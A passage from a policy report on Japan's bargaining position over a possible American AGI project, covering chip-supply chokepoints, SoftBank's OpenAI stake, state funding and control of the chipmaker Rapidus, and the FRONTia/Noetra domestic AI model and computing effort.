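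| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Secure supply chains | The same, with an effort to share technology | None | Risk of exclusion |
| Takaichi-Trump summit, March 2026 | More missile production, a secure government cloud | Joint missile development and production | None until the governments sign contracts | Reliance on US defence |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure | The same | None apparent | Pressure from other members |

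Like the others, the investment memorandum is not binding, yet Japan is paying out billions under it. Whether a future agreement on AGI is a treaty might therefore matter less to Tokyo than what Washington could do if Japan refused to comply, and how Japan could respond.

### Following Washington on chip equipment

Japan had already restricted its own industry at Washington's request. In October 2022 the United States limited sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. American equipment makers complained that Japanese and Dutch competitors could take their sales, and the restrictions would have had little effect if China could buy similar machines elsewhere. After talks with Washington, Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list, effective 23 July 2023.

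Japanese manufacturers now need a licence for each sale of the listed machines, which clean, coat, print, etch and test silicon wafers. An easier procedure covers 42 friendly countries and regions. China is not among them, though the rules do not name it as a target. The government said it was preventing military use of the technology and denied simply following another country.

The immediate cost to Japanese firms was lower than many had feared. Chinese factories rushed to buy older types of equipment that the rules did not cover, and China's share of sales at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest chip equipment maker, rose to about half in the spring of 2024 before later falling. The long-term cost could be much higher, because the controls gave Chinese customers a strong reason to develop domestic suppliers, which may eventually compete with Japanese companies in other countries too. China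 also responded by restricting exports of minerals that Japanese industry needs, although the United States was probably the main target of the first of these controls.

Because Washington needed Tokyo's cooperation, Japan could write its own control list under its own law and take several months over it. When the United States extended its controls to foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had comparable rules. Japan thus accepted Washington's general aim in exchange for some control over the details and protection from direct American regulation. It would have reason to seek a similar arrangement for AI models, with Japanese law and officials deciding who in Japan could use them.

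Washington could change its policy after its allies have lost business by supporting it. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, a powerful AI processor, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. Japan kept its equipment controls. A Japanese company could reasonably ask why it should give up Chinese customers to support a policy that the United States had relaxed for its own companies.

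### What an American project would need from Japan

The best AI chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan that rely on Japanese materials and machines. Machines coat each wafer with a light-sensitive material called photoresist and later develop it. Each layer's pattern comes from a plate called a mask, which must be almost free of defects. The finished chip goes into a package that connects it to a circuit board, and an insulating film separates the package's fine wiring.

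The table's shares for wafers and photoresist come from the ruling party's 2026 white paper. The others are rounded industry estimates. The last column is a rough judgement of how soon a complete cut-off would hurt chip production.

| Input | Japan's share of the world market | Main Japanese suppliers | Possible replacements | When a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 78%, and more for the most advanced types | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | American, German and South Korean producers | Within months, since it does not keep for long |
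| Coating and developing machines | About 90% | Tokyo Electron | Smaller foreign makers, and a dry process from Lam Research of the United States | Mainly when a factory expands |
| Inspection of patterned masks with extreme ultraviolet light | Almost 100% | Lasertec | Other methods, such as electron beams | Gradually, through more defects and slower work |
| Silicon wafers | 53% | Shin-Etsu, Sumco | Producers in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea | Within months, as stocks ran out |
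| Packaging film | More than 95% | Ajinomoto | Few at the same scale | Within months |

Japan sells about half the world's wafers, but several foreign companies make similar ones and could expand. Lasertec's market is much smaller, but its machine has no direct substitute. Packaging film may be Japan's strongest single source of bargaining power, because nearly every high-end processor uses it and one company, Ajinomoto, makes almost all of it in Japan.

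After finding another photoresist supplier, a chipmaker must adjust its process to the new material and check that the change does not reduce the number of working chips, which can easily take a year for an advanced product. A chipmaking machine takes longer to design, but one already installed keeps working after a dispute starts. To disrupt existing factories, Tokyo would have to stop the supply of spare parts and engineers, which would also do lasting damage to Japanese companies' reputations.

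An American project would therefore depend quite heavily on Japan for a few years. That might be long enough to matter if AGI were close. If AGI took a decade, the United States could pay for alternatives, and a threat from Tokyo would give it a good reason to start developing them.

### Could Japan withhold supplies?

Japan can legally restrict exports because the foreign exchange law behind its 2023 controls lets ministers require licences for listed goods. Using that law against the United States would be an extraordinary step, however. Japan needs the US promise to defend it far more than the United States needs any one material, and Washington could respond by casting doubt on that promise, raising tariffs or stopping exports of AI chips.

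A cut-off would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea before the United States, because much of the photoresist for AI chips goes to those two countries. Tokyo would have to restrict sales to its neighbours to put pressure on Washington. The Japanese suppliers Shin-Etsu and Sumco also make wafers in the United States, and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo has a plant in Oregon. Japanese export rules would not stop these plants from selling to American customers, although the plants may need some ingredients from Japan.

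Japan's export restrictions on South Korea in 2019 are the closest real test of its bargaining power. During a dispute over wartime forced labour, Tokyo tightened licensing for three materials, including advanced photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, a chemical for cleaning and etching chips. South Korean factories kept running. They got some photoresist from a Japanese-linked producer in Belgium. Korean companies expanded their output of hydrogen fluoride, and South Korea's imports of it from Japan fell by more than three-quarters between 2018 and 2020. Photoresist was harder to replace, and Japanese producers kept most of that business. Tokyo lifted the restrictions in 2023 without having won the dispute.

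South Korea had much less leverage over Japan than the United States has. If the threat worked poorly against South Korea, it is hardly credible against Washington. Japanese officials can still benefit from Japan's position without making a threat. During a shortage, they could encourage companies to favour projects that include Japan. They could also tie new factories to access agreements, or ask for a place on the committees that plan chip supply. The government has some direct influence through JSR, a leading photoresist maker that a state-backed fund bought in 2024.

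Japan's industrial strength gives it the most bargaining power when Washington wants it to restrict exports to another country, as in 2023, because Tokyo can then ask for something in return without threatening its protector. An American AGI project would probably lead Washington to seek tighter controls on China, so this kind of bargaining could arise again. Japan would have less to offer if it had already promised those controls through Pax Silica.

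### SoftBank's stake in OpenAI

SoftBank has given Japan a large financial interest in American AI. It had invested about $35 billion in OpenAI by the end of 2025 and committed another $30 billion in February 2026, which was to bring its stake to around 13 per cent. SoftBank is also a founding partner of Stargate, OpenAI's plan to build up to $500 billion of data centres in the United States. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, chairs the venture. SoftBank is developing sites in Texas and Ohio, and the Ohio power plant under the investment pledge is meant to supply a very large data-centre campus.

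SoftBank's stake in OpenAI gives the Japanese state no formal say in how OpenAI is run. SoftBank is a private company with duties to its own shareholders, and no Japanese law lets ministers direct how it votes its OpenAI shares. SoftBank also can't decide which governments may use OpenAI's models, either as a shareholder or through its role in Stargate. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and under the original Stargate arrangement SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations.

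American law would override any influence SoftBank had over OpenAI. If the US government took the 5 per cent stake reportedly under discussion, it would own less than half as much of OpenAI as SoftBank does. It could still stop OpenAI from serving Japanese customers, and SoftBank could not prevent this.

Tokyo may benefit informally from SoftBank's stake. Son can speak to Trump and to OpenAI's managers, and he could warn Japanese officials of a coming change or argue for exceptions for Japan. SoftBank is also involved in Japan's domestic model effort, so it has commercial reasons to want good relations with both governments. But if it had to choose, it might protect its American investment. A dispute over AI could also cause heavy losses for SoftBank and the Japanese banks that lend to it, so the stake may make Japan more cautious without giving it more bargaining power.

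### Fear of a bargain with China

Japan also worries that Washington might settle its differences with Beijing without consulting Tokyo. This form of abandonment could affect AI even if the defence treaty remained intact. The United States might relax controls on chips for China in return for rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It might also keep Japan out of an AI project to avoid upsetting a wider settlement. Trump's decision on Nvidia's H200 shows that he is willing to bargain over AI technology.

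Relations between Tokyo and Beijing were already poor. In November 2025 Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead to a Japanese military response, which infuriated China. In January 2026 Beijing banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan when they could add to Japan's military strength. An American deal that secured rare earths only for American companies would leave Japan exposed.

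Takaichi stayed in close contact with Trump around his September 2026 summit with President Xi Jinping. She met Trump in New York on 22 September, two days before he received Xi in Washington, and spoke to him by phone for 20 minutes after the summit. The Straits Times' *PM Takaichi says Japan, US agree to collaborate on various issues* (2026) reported that Trump explained the summit to her "in detail", and that they agreed to work together on China, including on economic security. Xi had recalled at the summit that China and the United States fought together against "Japanese militarist aggressors". Takaichi replied that Japan and the United States were now "allies with the highest mutual trust".

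Her access to Trump is valuable, but it gave her no part in the negotiations. She could state Japan's concerns beforehand and learn the results afterwards. She had also telephoned him after his visit to China in May. A similar arrangement for AGI would amount to consultation, the weakest form of voice. It would also depend on how well the two leaders got on.

Washington gave its allies a more visible role before the November summit between Trump and Xi. The San Francisco Declaration came out on 15 November, four days before the two were due to meet in Shenzhen. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) described it as a message to China, at a time when the Trump administration was complaining that Beijing had not eased its rare-earth restrictions enough. Joining the declaration let Japan show its support for the United States, but it may also have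 let Trump use that support in bargaining, since the declaration's reported terms do not stop Washington from making its own concessions.

Takaichi has not publicly distanced herself from Trump. After his party's heavy losses in the November midterm elections, she said she wanted to work with him to strengthen relations, according to Jiji Press's *Japan PM Takaichi Vows to Continue Cooperating with Trump* (2026). Her public warmth is a poor guide to what her government privately believes, because a prime minister who feared a deal made without her knowledge would also have good reason to sound confident of Trump's friendship.

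### Preference and pressure

Japan signed the investment memorandum while trying to protect its car industry from tariffs, so the terms may not show how much it would pay, or how little control it would accept, in a less tense negotiation. They do give some idea of its priorities. American officials had at first spoken of taking 90 per cent of the profits. Under the final text, Japan recovers its money with interest before that split applies, provided the project earns enough, and it may decline a project. Japanese negotiators seem to have worked harder to limit losses than to gain a share of the management.

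In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not use an emergency powers law to impose tariffs. This removed the legal basis for many of the duties in the original dispute and eased some of the pressure on Japan. Tokyo still kept to its pledge and agreed to a second round of projects a month later, which suggests that it valued the wider relationship with Washington or wanted some of the projects for their own sake. The evidence is not conclusive, because the tariffs on cars rested on a different law and survived the ruling.

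We can learn less from the weaker agreements. Japan lost almost nothing by signing the Technology Prosperity Deal, so its signature does not show how much it wanted joint AI research. The lack of a binding promise on model access is also hard to interpret, because neither government has published the negotiating record. Tokyo may have asked for such a promise and been refused, or it may not have thought one necessary before June 2026.

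Japan may get more bargaining power from the money it has not yet paid than from photoresist. The first two rounds of projects came to about $109 billion, a fifth of the pledge. For later rounds, Japan could ask for a guaranteed share of the computing time or chips from any AI facility it finances. The United States already states in the memorandum that it intends to arrange buyers for the projects' output, and Japanese officials can raise the matter in the consultation committee. Washington could refuse and threaten tariffs, but it would give up much less by granting this request than by giving Japan a vote.

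## Public money for the chipmaker Rapidus

Japan is financing chip and power projects in the United States, but it is also paying for a chipmaker at home. By December 2026 the government had committed about 2.6 trillion yen (roughly $17 billion) to Rapidus, which has not yet mass-produced a chip. This commitment is good evidence of how much the government will pay to depend less on foreign factories. But Rapidus relies on American technology, so it would protect Japan much better against a crisis in Taiwan than against a dispute with the United States.

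### What Rapidus is meant to make

Toyota, Sony, NTT and five other Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022, according to *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토* (권, 2026). Rapidus is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, as TSMC does in Taiwan. Its factory is in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido.

Rapidus wants to start with "2-nanometre" chips. The number is now a trade name for a generation of technology, and no important part of the chip is that small. Each generation fits more transistors, the switches that do the computing, into the same area and uses less electricity for the same work. In the 2-nanometre generation, the gate that turns each transistor on and off surrounds the channel that carries the current, which reduces leakage. AI data centres need such chips because electricity is one of their main costs.

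Japanese companies' share of world chip sales fell from 50.3 per cent in 1988 to 10 per cent in 2019, according to *日本Rapidus獲政府2.3兆日圓力挺 挑戰2奈米晶片盼重振半導體榮光* (吳, 2026). Japan remains strong in chip materials and equipment but fell far behind in making advanced processors. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) blames trade friction with the United States, weak demand at home and the industry's habit of trying to do everything itself. In its April 2026 briefing, METI justifies new chip factories on grounds of autonomy and indispensability, the two aims found throughout Japan's AI plans.

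### The money so far

Most of the state's support pays for research. METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026) lists ceilings for five fiscal years, which in Japan start in April, totaling 2.354 trillion yen. The government has also bought shares. The table combines the two, in billions of yen.

| Decision | Type | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | Research | 70 | 70 |
| Fiscal 2023 | Research | 260 | 330 |
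| Fiscal 2024 | Research | 590 | 920 |
| Fiscal 2025 | Research | 802.5 | 1,722.5 |
| February 2026 | Shares | 100 | 1,822.5 |
| April 2026, for fiscal 2026 | Research | 631.5 | 2,454 |
| June 2026 | Shares | 150 | 2,604 |
| Planned, fiscal 2027 | Research | About 300 | About 2,904 |
| Planned, fiscal 2027 to 2029 | Shares | 400 | About 3,304 |

Published totals differ mainly because some leave out the government's share purchases. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026) gives 2.454 trillion yen, which includes the first 100 billion yen of shares. TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026) adds the second purchase to reach 2.6 trillion. The last two rows are not yet commitments. METI has requested 150 billion yen for shares in fiscal 2027 and hopes to ask for 250 billion more over the following two years, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest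 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026).

Private investors have contributed much less. In February, 32 companies put in 167.6 billion yen, more than the 130 billion the government had expected. That investment, the state's 250 billion and about 7 billion from the founders make up the total of 424.95 billion yen reported in Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026).

Rapidus expects to invest over 7 trillion yen, with more than 4 trillion going to the 2-nanometre generation and at least 3 trillion to later ones. An older figure of about 5 trillion yen, in Jiji Press' *ラピダスに追加支援8025億円 半導体支援で25年度* (2025), covered only the cost of reaching mass production. The company hopes to raise about 1 trillion yen in private equity and at least 2 trillion in loans. If it raised those amounts and the state paid everything now planned, it would have about 6.3 trillion yen, and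 the rest would have to come from sales or more borrowing.

The government's risk is larger than its spending because it plans to guarantee some of Rapidus's loans. If the company failed, taxpayers could lose the research money and the value of the shares, and still have to repay banks for the guaranteed loans.

METI's June 2026 plan would also give the state shares in Rapidus in exchange for equipment the state has already paid for. A government agency owns the research programme's machines and would transfer them to Rapidus after outside experts had checked their value. These shares would increase the state's stake without new spending, so adding their value to the total would count the same money twice.

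### How the state controls the company

The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body, holds the government's shares, many of which normally carry no votes. Under METI's investment conditions, IPA's voting share may exceed that of the largest private shareholder by at most one percentage point, however much the state invests. Under this limit, IPA had 11.5 per cent of the votes in February 2026.

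The government chose a low figure partly so that managers could act quickly. METI's advisory council also worried that political or diplomatic problems could make it harder for Rapidus to win customers and raise money. An American chip designer might hesitate to hand its plans to a company that the Japanese government ran.

IPA can convert its non-voting shares into voting ones if Rapidus is likely to become insolvent, its main managers are incapacitated for a long time, or there is serious misconduct such as false accounts, and talks with the managers fail to help. IPA would then have votes in proportion to all its shares. After the first investment, this meant up to 40 per cent of the votes, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026). The second investment raised the state's share of the capital to about 59 per cent, enough to outvote all other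 shareholders after a conversion. Rapidus's finance chief has spoken of two-thirds or more, which the state could reach with further shares, such as those it will receive for the equipment.

That stake could also shrink. If Rapidus raised its full 1 trillion yen from private investors at the same share price, even a state investment of 650 billion yen would be about 39 per cent of the capital, excluding the shares for equipment.

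IPA's golden share gives it a veto regardless of how many votes it holds. The veto covers mergers, new share issues, share transfers that need the company's approval, and the sale of important core technology. It also covers contracts with other companies that involve core technology and could significantly affect the business, so Tokyo could block a technical partnership. It applies to the choice of directors only when a private shareholder, alone or with its partners, holds at least 5 per cent of the votes. IPA must consult the industry minister, who can agree to a veto if the company's decision would threaten economic security or the government's chip policy.

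The Japanese government could use these powers to stop an American company from buying Rapidus or taking over its technology. But the powers do not cover ordinary sales, so ministers could not use the golden share to reserve chips for a Japanese AI laboratory. They would need to make that a condition of their funding or negotiate it with the company. They also could not use the veto to make a foreign supplier deliver a machine.

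### Technical progress

Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025 and soon made working 2-nanometre transistors. In December 2025 it gave some potential customers an early process design kit, the set of rules and models that engineers need to design a chip for a particular factory. According to METI's June 2026 briefing, outside experts had found good progress in both chipmaking and packaging.

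Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, later reported that the company had not yet made working SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. SRAM is a much harder test than a single transistor because each memory cell normally needs six closely matched transistors, and a processor contains many millions of cells. Rapidus needed to finish this step by the summer, according to AiSeek's *Rapidus risks missing its March 2028 mass-production target after SRAM setback* (2026), a summary of press reports that relied on unnamed sources. The company said its research was confidential and that it still aimed to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026).

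On 3 December, Nikkei reported that only the standard chips, for uses such as cars and robots, would meet that schedule. Faisal (2026) explains in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* that chips for AI data centres will follow in fiscal 2028 or later, because customers are asking for more and the design kit is more complex. Rapidus's business plan had prioritised orders for these chips, so the delay affects the customers it needs most.

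No yield for the pilot line is publicly known. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and a common approximation is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of serious defects per unit of area. Suppose a factory has 0.5 defects per square centimetre. A chip of 1 square centimetre would have a yield of about 61 per cent, but a large AI chip of 8 square centimetres would have a yield of only 2 per cent. If the factory cut its defects to 0.1, the yields would rise to 90 and 45 per cent. These defect rates are invented, but they show why a new factory might be able to sell small chips well before it could make large AI processors at a profit. METI has a defect target for fiscal 2026 but has not published the number.

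### Customers

In April 2026 Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies, and talks with about ten had reached the stage of rough price estimates, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). Most were foreign. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) noted that by July the company still had no customer committed to buying in volume.

Fujitsu and IBM are the best-known companies with plans to have Rapidus make chips for them. These plans are useful but are weak evidence of wider demand. IBM supplies Rapidus with its technology, so it has its own reasons to want the factory to succeed. Fujitsu, despite its close ties to the Japanese government, has gone elsewhere for its next big server processor, MONAKA, due in 2027. The American company Broadcom began shipping the 2-nanometre part for it in February 2026, well before Rapidus could have made one.

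Rapidus planned to begin making test chips to customers' designs by late 2026, according to TrendForce (2026). These chips are the next sign to look for, though a customer that paid for one could still place its main order with TSMC.

### Dependence on American technology

METI's research programme is explicitly a joint effort with the United States. IBM developed the basic 2-nanometre process, and Rapidus sent engineers to IBM's laboratory in Albany, New York, to learn and improve it before bringing it to Chitose. The Belgian research centre imec helps with printing the circuits. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that do this, but they contain important American parts. Rapidus also works with Synopsys and Cadence, the American companies whose software most engineers use to design advanced chips.

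There is no sign that the US government wants to stop Rapidus, and it has good reasons to want another source of advanced chips outside Taiwan. But it would have several ways to stop the company, because American export controls can apply to foreign products made with American technology. The table gives a rough judgement of their effects.

| US decision | Effect within weeks | Effect over a year or more | Possible replacement |
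|---|---|---|---|
| End IBM's help | Engineers solve faults more slowly | Harder to develop later generations | Partial, from imec and Rapidus's own staff |
| Stop design software | Customers cannot finish new designs | Few new products to make | None of equal quality |
| Block machine parts and repairs | Little, while stocks last | Output falls and may stop | Japanese suppliers for some steps, but not for ASML's machines |
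| Ban sales to certain customers | Those orders end | Other buyers may stay away | Customers that Washington accepts |

Blocking parts and repairs would be the surest way to stop production, because an advanced factory needs constant maintenance. Losing IBM's help would matter most before mass production begins, while Rapidus is still trying to make the process work. If IBM withdrew later, Japanese engineers would keep what they had learned, although American law might restrict how they could use it.

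Washington has used two of these methods against China. In 2020 it barred foreign foundries that used American technology from making chips for Huawei without a licence, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. In May 2025 it told the main design-software companies to stop selling to China, then reversed the decision about five weeks later during trade talks. Treating Japan this way would be extraordinary, but the software case is still a warning because Washington imposed the restriction quickly and lifted it as part of a bargain.

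### The case against Rapidus

Sceptics doubt that a new company can catch up with TSMC, which began mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. TSMC reportedly plans to spend about 4.4 trillion yen on three more 2-nanometre factories in Taiwan, slightly more than Rapidus's minimum estimate of the cost of its whole 2-nanometre business. TSMC can spread its research costs over far more chips and already has the customers. It also plans an improved 2-nanometre process for 2028, so Rapidus's first data-centre chips could face newer competition as soon as they appear.

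The Japanese state also has a poor record of rescuing electronics companies. Elpida, a memory-chip maker, went bankrupt in 2012, three years after receiving public support, and the American company Micron bought it. Japan Display, which a state-backed fund helped to create in 2012, made losses for most of the following decade. Both companies were formed by combining struggling businesses, though, while Rapidus is a new company with a foreign technology partner.

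Some critics object to how the government makes its decisions. Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist lawmaker, calculated in a handout to a Diet committee that the state had put 5.8 trillion yen into its chip funds over seven years, including money for companies other than Rapidus (辰巳, 2025). He also listed Tetsuro Higashi, Rapidus's chairman, as head of METI's advisory council on chip strategy. Higashi's dual role is a reason to give less weight to the ministry's assurances, though it does not show that anyone acted improperly. METI has since added outside technical reviews and a separate committee to monitor Rapidus.

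Supporters reply that the market has room for another supplier. METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要* forecasts that the supply of 2-nanometre chips will fall 10 to 30 per cent short of demand in 2030. TSMC's capacity for 2026 was reportedly full, which makes the forecast plausible. But the forecast comes from Rapidus's own plan and could prove wrong if TSMC and Samsung expand quickly or spending on AI falls.

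Rapidus also says it will compete on speed. Most factories process wafers in batches at some steps, while Rapidus intends to process every wafer individually throughout. Its engineers would get data from each wafer and correct faults sooner, and the company would deliver small orders faster. This could suit companies that want specialised chips in modest numbers, but it would be less useful to customers that need large numbers of identical processors at the lowest price.

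Rapidus may well make some saleable chips by March 2028, but it is much less likely to become a large supplier of AI processors by then. Its business plan leaves little room for delay. The company expects its operations to bring in more cash than they use from around fiscal 2029, and hopes to list on the stock market around fiscal 2031. If customers come late, the government will have to choose between paying more and writing off what it has spent.

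### Autonomy or value to allies

If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan's factories, Rapidus would let Japan make at least some advanced chips at home, provided that American and Dutch suppliers kept supporting the plant. If Japan had a dispute with Washington and the US restricted only its access to AI models, the factory would keep running, and Japanese companies could use its chips to run their own models. A wider embargo would damage the factory too.

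The project's value to the United States is also mostly in the future. A reliable Japanese foundry would give American chip designers a second source and make an AGI project less vulnerable to an attack on Taiwan. But TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, and Samsung is building a factory for 2-nanometre chips in Texas. Japanese materials are currently much more useful to an American AGI project than Japanese processors, and Washington will have little reason to make concessions for access to Rapidus until it can produce large AI chips in quantity.

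The public money could therefore give Japan more autonomy and make it more valuable to its allies, but the autonomy would apply mainly in crises in which Washington is on Japan's side. Tokyo seems to accept that limit. It chose an American process and sent its engineers to New York to learn it, but it insisted that the factory be in Japan and kept a veto over who could acquire the technology. If it approached an AGI project in the same way, it would accept American leadership but ask that Japanese researchers take part and that some of the resulting capacity be in Japan.

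## Domestic computing power and Japanese AI models

Rapidus may one day make chips for Japanese AI, but Japan would also need computers and models to replace any American services it lost. METI is paying for both through FRONTia, a project to develop foundation models for robots and other machines. FRONTia has up to 1 trillion yen over five years, which is large for Japanese research but small compared with what the leading American laboratories spend.

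### FRONTia and Noetra

A new company, Noetra, leads the project. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda each took a stake of more than 10 per cent, according to The Nation's *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture*. SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI for robots* (2026) reported in April that SoftBank and NEC would develop the AI and Honda would use it first, in self-driving vehicles.

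Noetra has 44 investors, including the four core firms, according to the firms' joint announcement in July (Honda, *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*). The investors include Japan's three largest banks, several steelmakers, the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, and the AI developers Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. The announcement lists 42 of the 44, and NTT, which has its own AI models, is not among those named.

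The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a government agency, manages the project for METI. On 30 June it chose Noetra and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) to carry it out. They will get 387.3 billion yen in the first year, Asia Times reported. The government is raising the money through bonds for its green transition, according to The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*. This may be one reason the official aims include saving energy in factories.

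NEDO is commissioning the research itself instead of subsidising a company's own project because, according to the project's basic plan, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, the chips cost too much for one Japanese company to buy alone. NEDO also says that foreign governments could transform the market for general-purpose models by applying their trade controls abroad. It wrote this in March 2026, three months before Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, so fear of such a restriction was already part of the case for FRONTia.

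Noetra is responsible for building the models, while AIST leads research into new methods. Daisuke Okanohara, the chief executive of Preferred Networks, directs model development at Noetra, according to Preferred Networks (2026). The plan has three stages:

- a reasoning model for language, with work starting in fiscal 2026
- a model that also handles images, video and sound, by fiscal 2028
- a model that understands physical properties and space, around fiscal 2030

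SiliconANGLE reported a target size of a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but NEDO's plan does not require any particular size. According to the plan, no established test exists for models that combine so many kinds of data, so officials will review the targets every year. Outside experts will also assess the models annually, and NEDO can then change the goals or end the project. This flexibility is sensible in a fast-moving field, but it also makes it easier to lower a target that Noetra is about to miss.

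Progress since July has mostly been organisational. Noetra said at a workshop that month that it would begin by hiring and training engineers and researchers, and planned to have about 100 of them in fiscal 2026, according to GENIAC (2026), the website of an older METI programme for AI developers. Noetra is not known to have released a model by early December.

### The Nvidia platform

Noetra will start on computers that Japanese companies already operate. Its own platform will have about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Construction is due to begin in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. NVIDIA (2026) puts the data centre's capacity at 140 megawatts and says that it will support models of around a trillion parameters as it expands. Nvidia is supplying the processors, network and reference design. The cost is undisclosed, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory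 for robots*. At an assumed $60,000 for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment, the total would be about $1.65 billion, more than a quarter of FRONTia's budget.

The platform would be a very large step up for Japan. Its theoretical speed is at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0, AIST's supercomputer for AI research, according to IDC's *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026). A common formula helps show what this means in practice. For a model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the arithmetic needed for training is roughly

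operations = 6 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training text. Japan's National Institute of Informatics used about 12 trillion tokens for a new model, which it announced in National Institute of Informatics' *NII develops new domestic LL trained on a high-quality corpus* (2026). A trillion-parameter model with the same amount of text would need 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

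If each Rubin chip sustained 5 × 10^15 operations a second, about 30 per cent of its theoretical peak, the full platform would finish the run in six days. The same run would take about six months on all of ABCI 3.0. Real projects also need many trial runs and further training afterwards, and video would add a lot of data. Noetra should still have enough computing power for a trillion-parameter model once the platform opens, but until then it will have to share much smaller machines.

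At the estimated speed, Noetra's platform could perform 10^27 operations in about 12 weeks. That is the most that Forethought's draft treaty for an American AGI project would let members use without approval, so from 2028 joining would restrict what Japan could do with its own computers.

### Public and subsidised computing

FRONTia builds on earlier schemes. METI and NEDO have helped Japanese developers obtain computing power since February 2024 through the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC). METI also subsidises private cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. In April 2024 it offered five companies up to 72.5 billion yen for AI computing, most of it to Sakura Internet, and the following month it offered SoftBank up to 42.1 billion yen.

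These subsidies give Japan clouds that Japanese companies own and operate, but much of the equipment is American. For example, the telecommunications company KDDI planned a data centre in Sakai, near Osaka, with an Nvidia-based system built by the American company HPE, according to Converge Digest's *HPE and KDDI to Deploy Liquid Cooled NVIDIA Blackwell AI Cluster*. Japanese ownership still matters because the operator answers first to Japanese law and has its own staff on site. An American cloud company might have to obey a US government order even in its Japanese data centres.

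### How Japan's spending compares

FRONTia's five-year budget of one trillion yen is about $6.2 billion. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $118 million a day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). FRONTia's budget would have covered that loss for 52 days.

The comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, because OpenAI also pays for the computers that serve more than a billion users, and Noetra will run no comparable service. Noetra can also use other companies' published methods, and a model for factories does not need to do everything a general-purpose one does. But OpenAI's costs for the quarter were roughly $21 billion (its loss plus about $10 billion of revenue), while FRONTia will spend an average of $310 million a quarter. Even if only a tenth of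 OpenAI's costs went on developing models, that would be nearly seven times FRONTia's spending.

Japan is also far behind in data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) that Elon Musk's Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. Noetra's 140 megawatts would be about 15 per cent of that, or less if the 140 megawatts includes cooling. In 2025, SoftBank announced a data centre of about 150 megawatts in Sakai. Noetra's platform will be in Sakai too, according to a Nikkei report relayed by 凤凰网's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), so the two plans may overlap. If they are separate, their combined capacity would be about 31 per cent of Colossus 2's in 2026.

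### What counts as a Japanese model

Japanese companies use the word "domestic" for models with different origins. Some companies train a model from scratch, while others take weights that a foreign laboratory has published and train them further on Japanese material, which is much cheaper. Sakana AI's Fugu divides a task among several other companies' models and combines their outputs.

| Model | Developer | Origin |
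|---|---|---|
| PLaMo 3.0 Prime | Preferred Networks | Developer's own model series, trained on Japanese data |
| tsuzumi 2 | NTT | Trained from scratch |
| Takane | Fujitsu | Developed with the Canadian company Cohere from Cohere's own model |
| Namazu Small | Sakana AI | Nvidia's published Nemotron 3 Nano weights |
| Earlier Namazu models | Sakana AI | Weights published by Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek |
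| Fugu | Sakana AI | Other companies' models working together |
| Sawara, due from 2027 | Sakana AI | To be trained from scratch |

Sakana released Namazu Small, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 25 November 2026. It had a higher average score across a set of tests than an Nvidia model four times its size, according to 日本時事新聞's *サカナAI、300億パラメータの「Namazu Small」 4倍規模のNVIDIAモデルも試験平均で上回る* (2026). Small models matter for a country short of computing power because a hospital or factory can run one on its own machines. But Sakana started from Nvidia's work, so the result is better evidence of skill in adapting models than of an ability to train one from scratch.

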